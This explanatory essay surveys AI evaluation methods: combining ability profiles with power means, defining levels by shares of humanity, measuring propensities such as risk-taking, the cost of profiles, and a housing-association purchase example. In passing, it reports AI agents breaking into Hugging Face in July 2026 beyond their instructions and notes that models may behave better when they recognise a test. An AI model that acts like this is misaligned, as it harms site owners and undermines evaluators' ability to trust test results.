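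The researchers profiled six AI systems on the same abilities and combined the two sets of numbers:

S = (w₁θ₁ᵖ + w₂θ₂ᵖ + … + wₙθₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The w's are the employees' points as shares of the total, and the θ's are the system's levels. The setting p determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values make weak abilities count for more, and at the extreme only the weakest one matters. An assistant that writes well may make up for a mediocre memory by taking notes, but someone who has never learned to steer a car can't make up for that with excellent spatial sense. By default, the researchers use the limit as p approaches 0. This is the geometric mean, which multiplies the levels instead of adding them.

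They found that the systems differed more across abilities than across model families. This partly supports a single scale, because if different developers' systems tend to be strong and weak at the same things, one number can rank them without losing much. But it would be a bad guide to which jobs any of them can do, because each system's levels vary so much across abilities. The employees' answers also support a single scale, since different activities mostly needed the same core abilities. A ranking weighted towards those abilities could serve many kinds of office.

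Six systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the profiles were less detailed than Prunty and colleagues had planned. They started with 18 abilities but dropped two because GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash didn't agree on which questions required them. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one ability usually required several others. The final scores are only for comparison and don't give a chance of success, so they recommend using the scores to decide what to try first.

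### Levels as shares of humanity

A level of 4.3 means little to most people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to define levels by how many people in the world could answer a question:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred can, and level 3 if one in a thousand can. A level would then mean the same thing in reasoning as in knowledge, unlike points on two different benchmarks.

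Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers had to estimate p. They took questions with public success rates from sources such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They then gave a language model each question, its success rate and a description of the people who had taken the test, and asked it to estimate the rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

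The researchers checked the method by estimating a test's overall results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions had low errors. But estimating results for all of humanity from those of schoolchildren is harder, and there are no worldwide results to check those estimates against. After adjusting the scales, the researchers found that, relative to people, current AI systems rank higher in knowledge than in other abilities.

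Even a perfect scale of this kind could mislead an employer. A question about drug doses that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3, although almost every pharmacist may know the answer. A system at that level would do far better than the average person but might still be useless to a pharmacy. *Levels of AGI* compares systems with skilled adults instead, which suits hiring better but makes it harder to compare different skills.

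### What a system tends to do

All these scales measure what a system can do. A *propensity* is what it tends to do, such as taking risks, flattering its users or answering when it doesn't know. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, note that capability measurement is moving from benchmark averages to underlying abilities. They cite General Scales and the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose 2025 AI Capability Indicators give policymakers separate scales for different abilities. There was no comparable method for measuring propensities, and the researchers propose one.

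The main difference is that more of a propensity isn't always better. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best choice if the aim is to earn the most over many rounds. A system that is too cautious will take the $10, and a reckless one will go for the $500.

The formula therefore has two limits, l and u, with a band of suitable behaviour between them:

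P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is the system's propensity, here its aversion to risk, and a determines how sharply success falls outside the band. A is a constant that makes success certain in the middle. For the money question the researchers put the limits at −3 and 1. If a is 1.65, a system at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time and one at 3 only about 4% of the time. If the upper limit is removed, the formula becomes the usual one for capability, in which more is always better.

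Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: taking risks, seeking company, speaking beyond one's knowledge, and preferring red to blue. They pushed models from six families towards and away from each propensity and measured how far each model shifted. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

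Whether a system can be trusted depends more directly on its propensities than on its capabilities. The researchers give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by age or gender. It would get full marks on a capability test that left out those two details, and a firm that relied on the result would get unfair assignments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed skill, but equally skilled agents that kept to their instructions would have left the site alone.

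The researchers made their questions easy so that a wrong answer would point to a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Ren and colleagues found that many safety tests mostly measure capability, and easy questions are a good way to address that problem. But choosing between a red pot of money and a blue one is very different from deciding whether to attack a website. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. And since the researchers could shift a model's propensities, a result applies only to the model with particular instructions and may not hold in another deployment.

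### What profiles cost

Profiles need more testing than a single score does. An index can rank models with a few dozen tasks per benchmark, whereas Zhou and colleagues ran each model on more than 16,000 questions. That is affordable for short text questions, and the preprint reports consistent results from a much smaller selection. Long tasks can be much more expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting cost about $10 per task on the Intelligence Index, so testing one model on 16,000 tasks at that price would cost about $160,000.

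Someone also has to choose a profile's scales. General Scales and the workplace study both began with 18 abilities, but the lists differ. For example, only the workplace study has several scales for memory, and only General Scales divides knowledge into five subjects. The group that rebuilt Epoch's index chose four axes. A profile therefore still involves value judgements, as an index does, but it lets readers decide how much each ability matters.

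Most of the evidence for these methods comes from one network of researchers. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, co-wrote the papers on General Scales, workplace profiles, human scales and propensities. Tests by people with no stake in the approach would strengthen the case for it.

The last drawback of a profile is that someone still has to turn it into a decision. A buyer comparing two profiles has to choose one system, and a regulator has to approve a system or refuse it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) call ranking by a single number "easy and actionable", although they think it is often much more important to know when and why models fail.

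### One purchase with the weights stated

Suppose a housing association wants a system to draft replies to tenants' letters. Before looking at any scores, its staff divide 100 points among three abilities. They then get these invented levels for two systems:

| | Points | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and writing letters | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Working out what a tenant needs | 40 | 2 | 5 |
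| Knowing the housing rules | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.6** | **5.0** |
| **Geometric mean** | | **4.6** | **5.0** |
| **Weakest ability** | | **2.0** | **5.0** |

A wins on the weighted average, and B wins on the geometric mean and the weakest ability. The association has to decide whether good writing can make up for misunderstanding the tenant. If staff read every draft and correct the misunderstandings, perhaps it can, and the average is a fair measure. If no one checks the replies before they go out, a polished answer to the wrong question is of little use, so either of the other two measures is a better choice.

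Some requirements should be minimum conditions rather than weights. The association might reject any system that invents housing rules in more than 1% of test letters, however well it writes, because a wrong answer about an eviction notice could lead to someone losing their home. It can consider price last, when choosing among the systems that pass. Regulators can set minimum conditions in the same way, and OpenAI already does something similar when it ties safeguards to separate thresholds for hacking and biology.

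If the association publishes its points and formula with the invitation to bid, the company behind A can see why it lost. It might argue that 40 points is too many for working out what tenants need. The association can reply that, on the geometric mean, A would win only if that figure fell to 33 or less. The two sides can then argue about whether a figure that low would serve tenants well.
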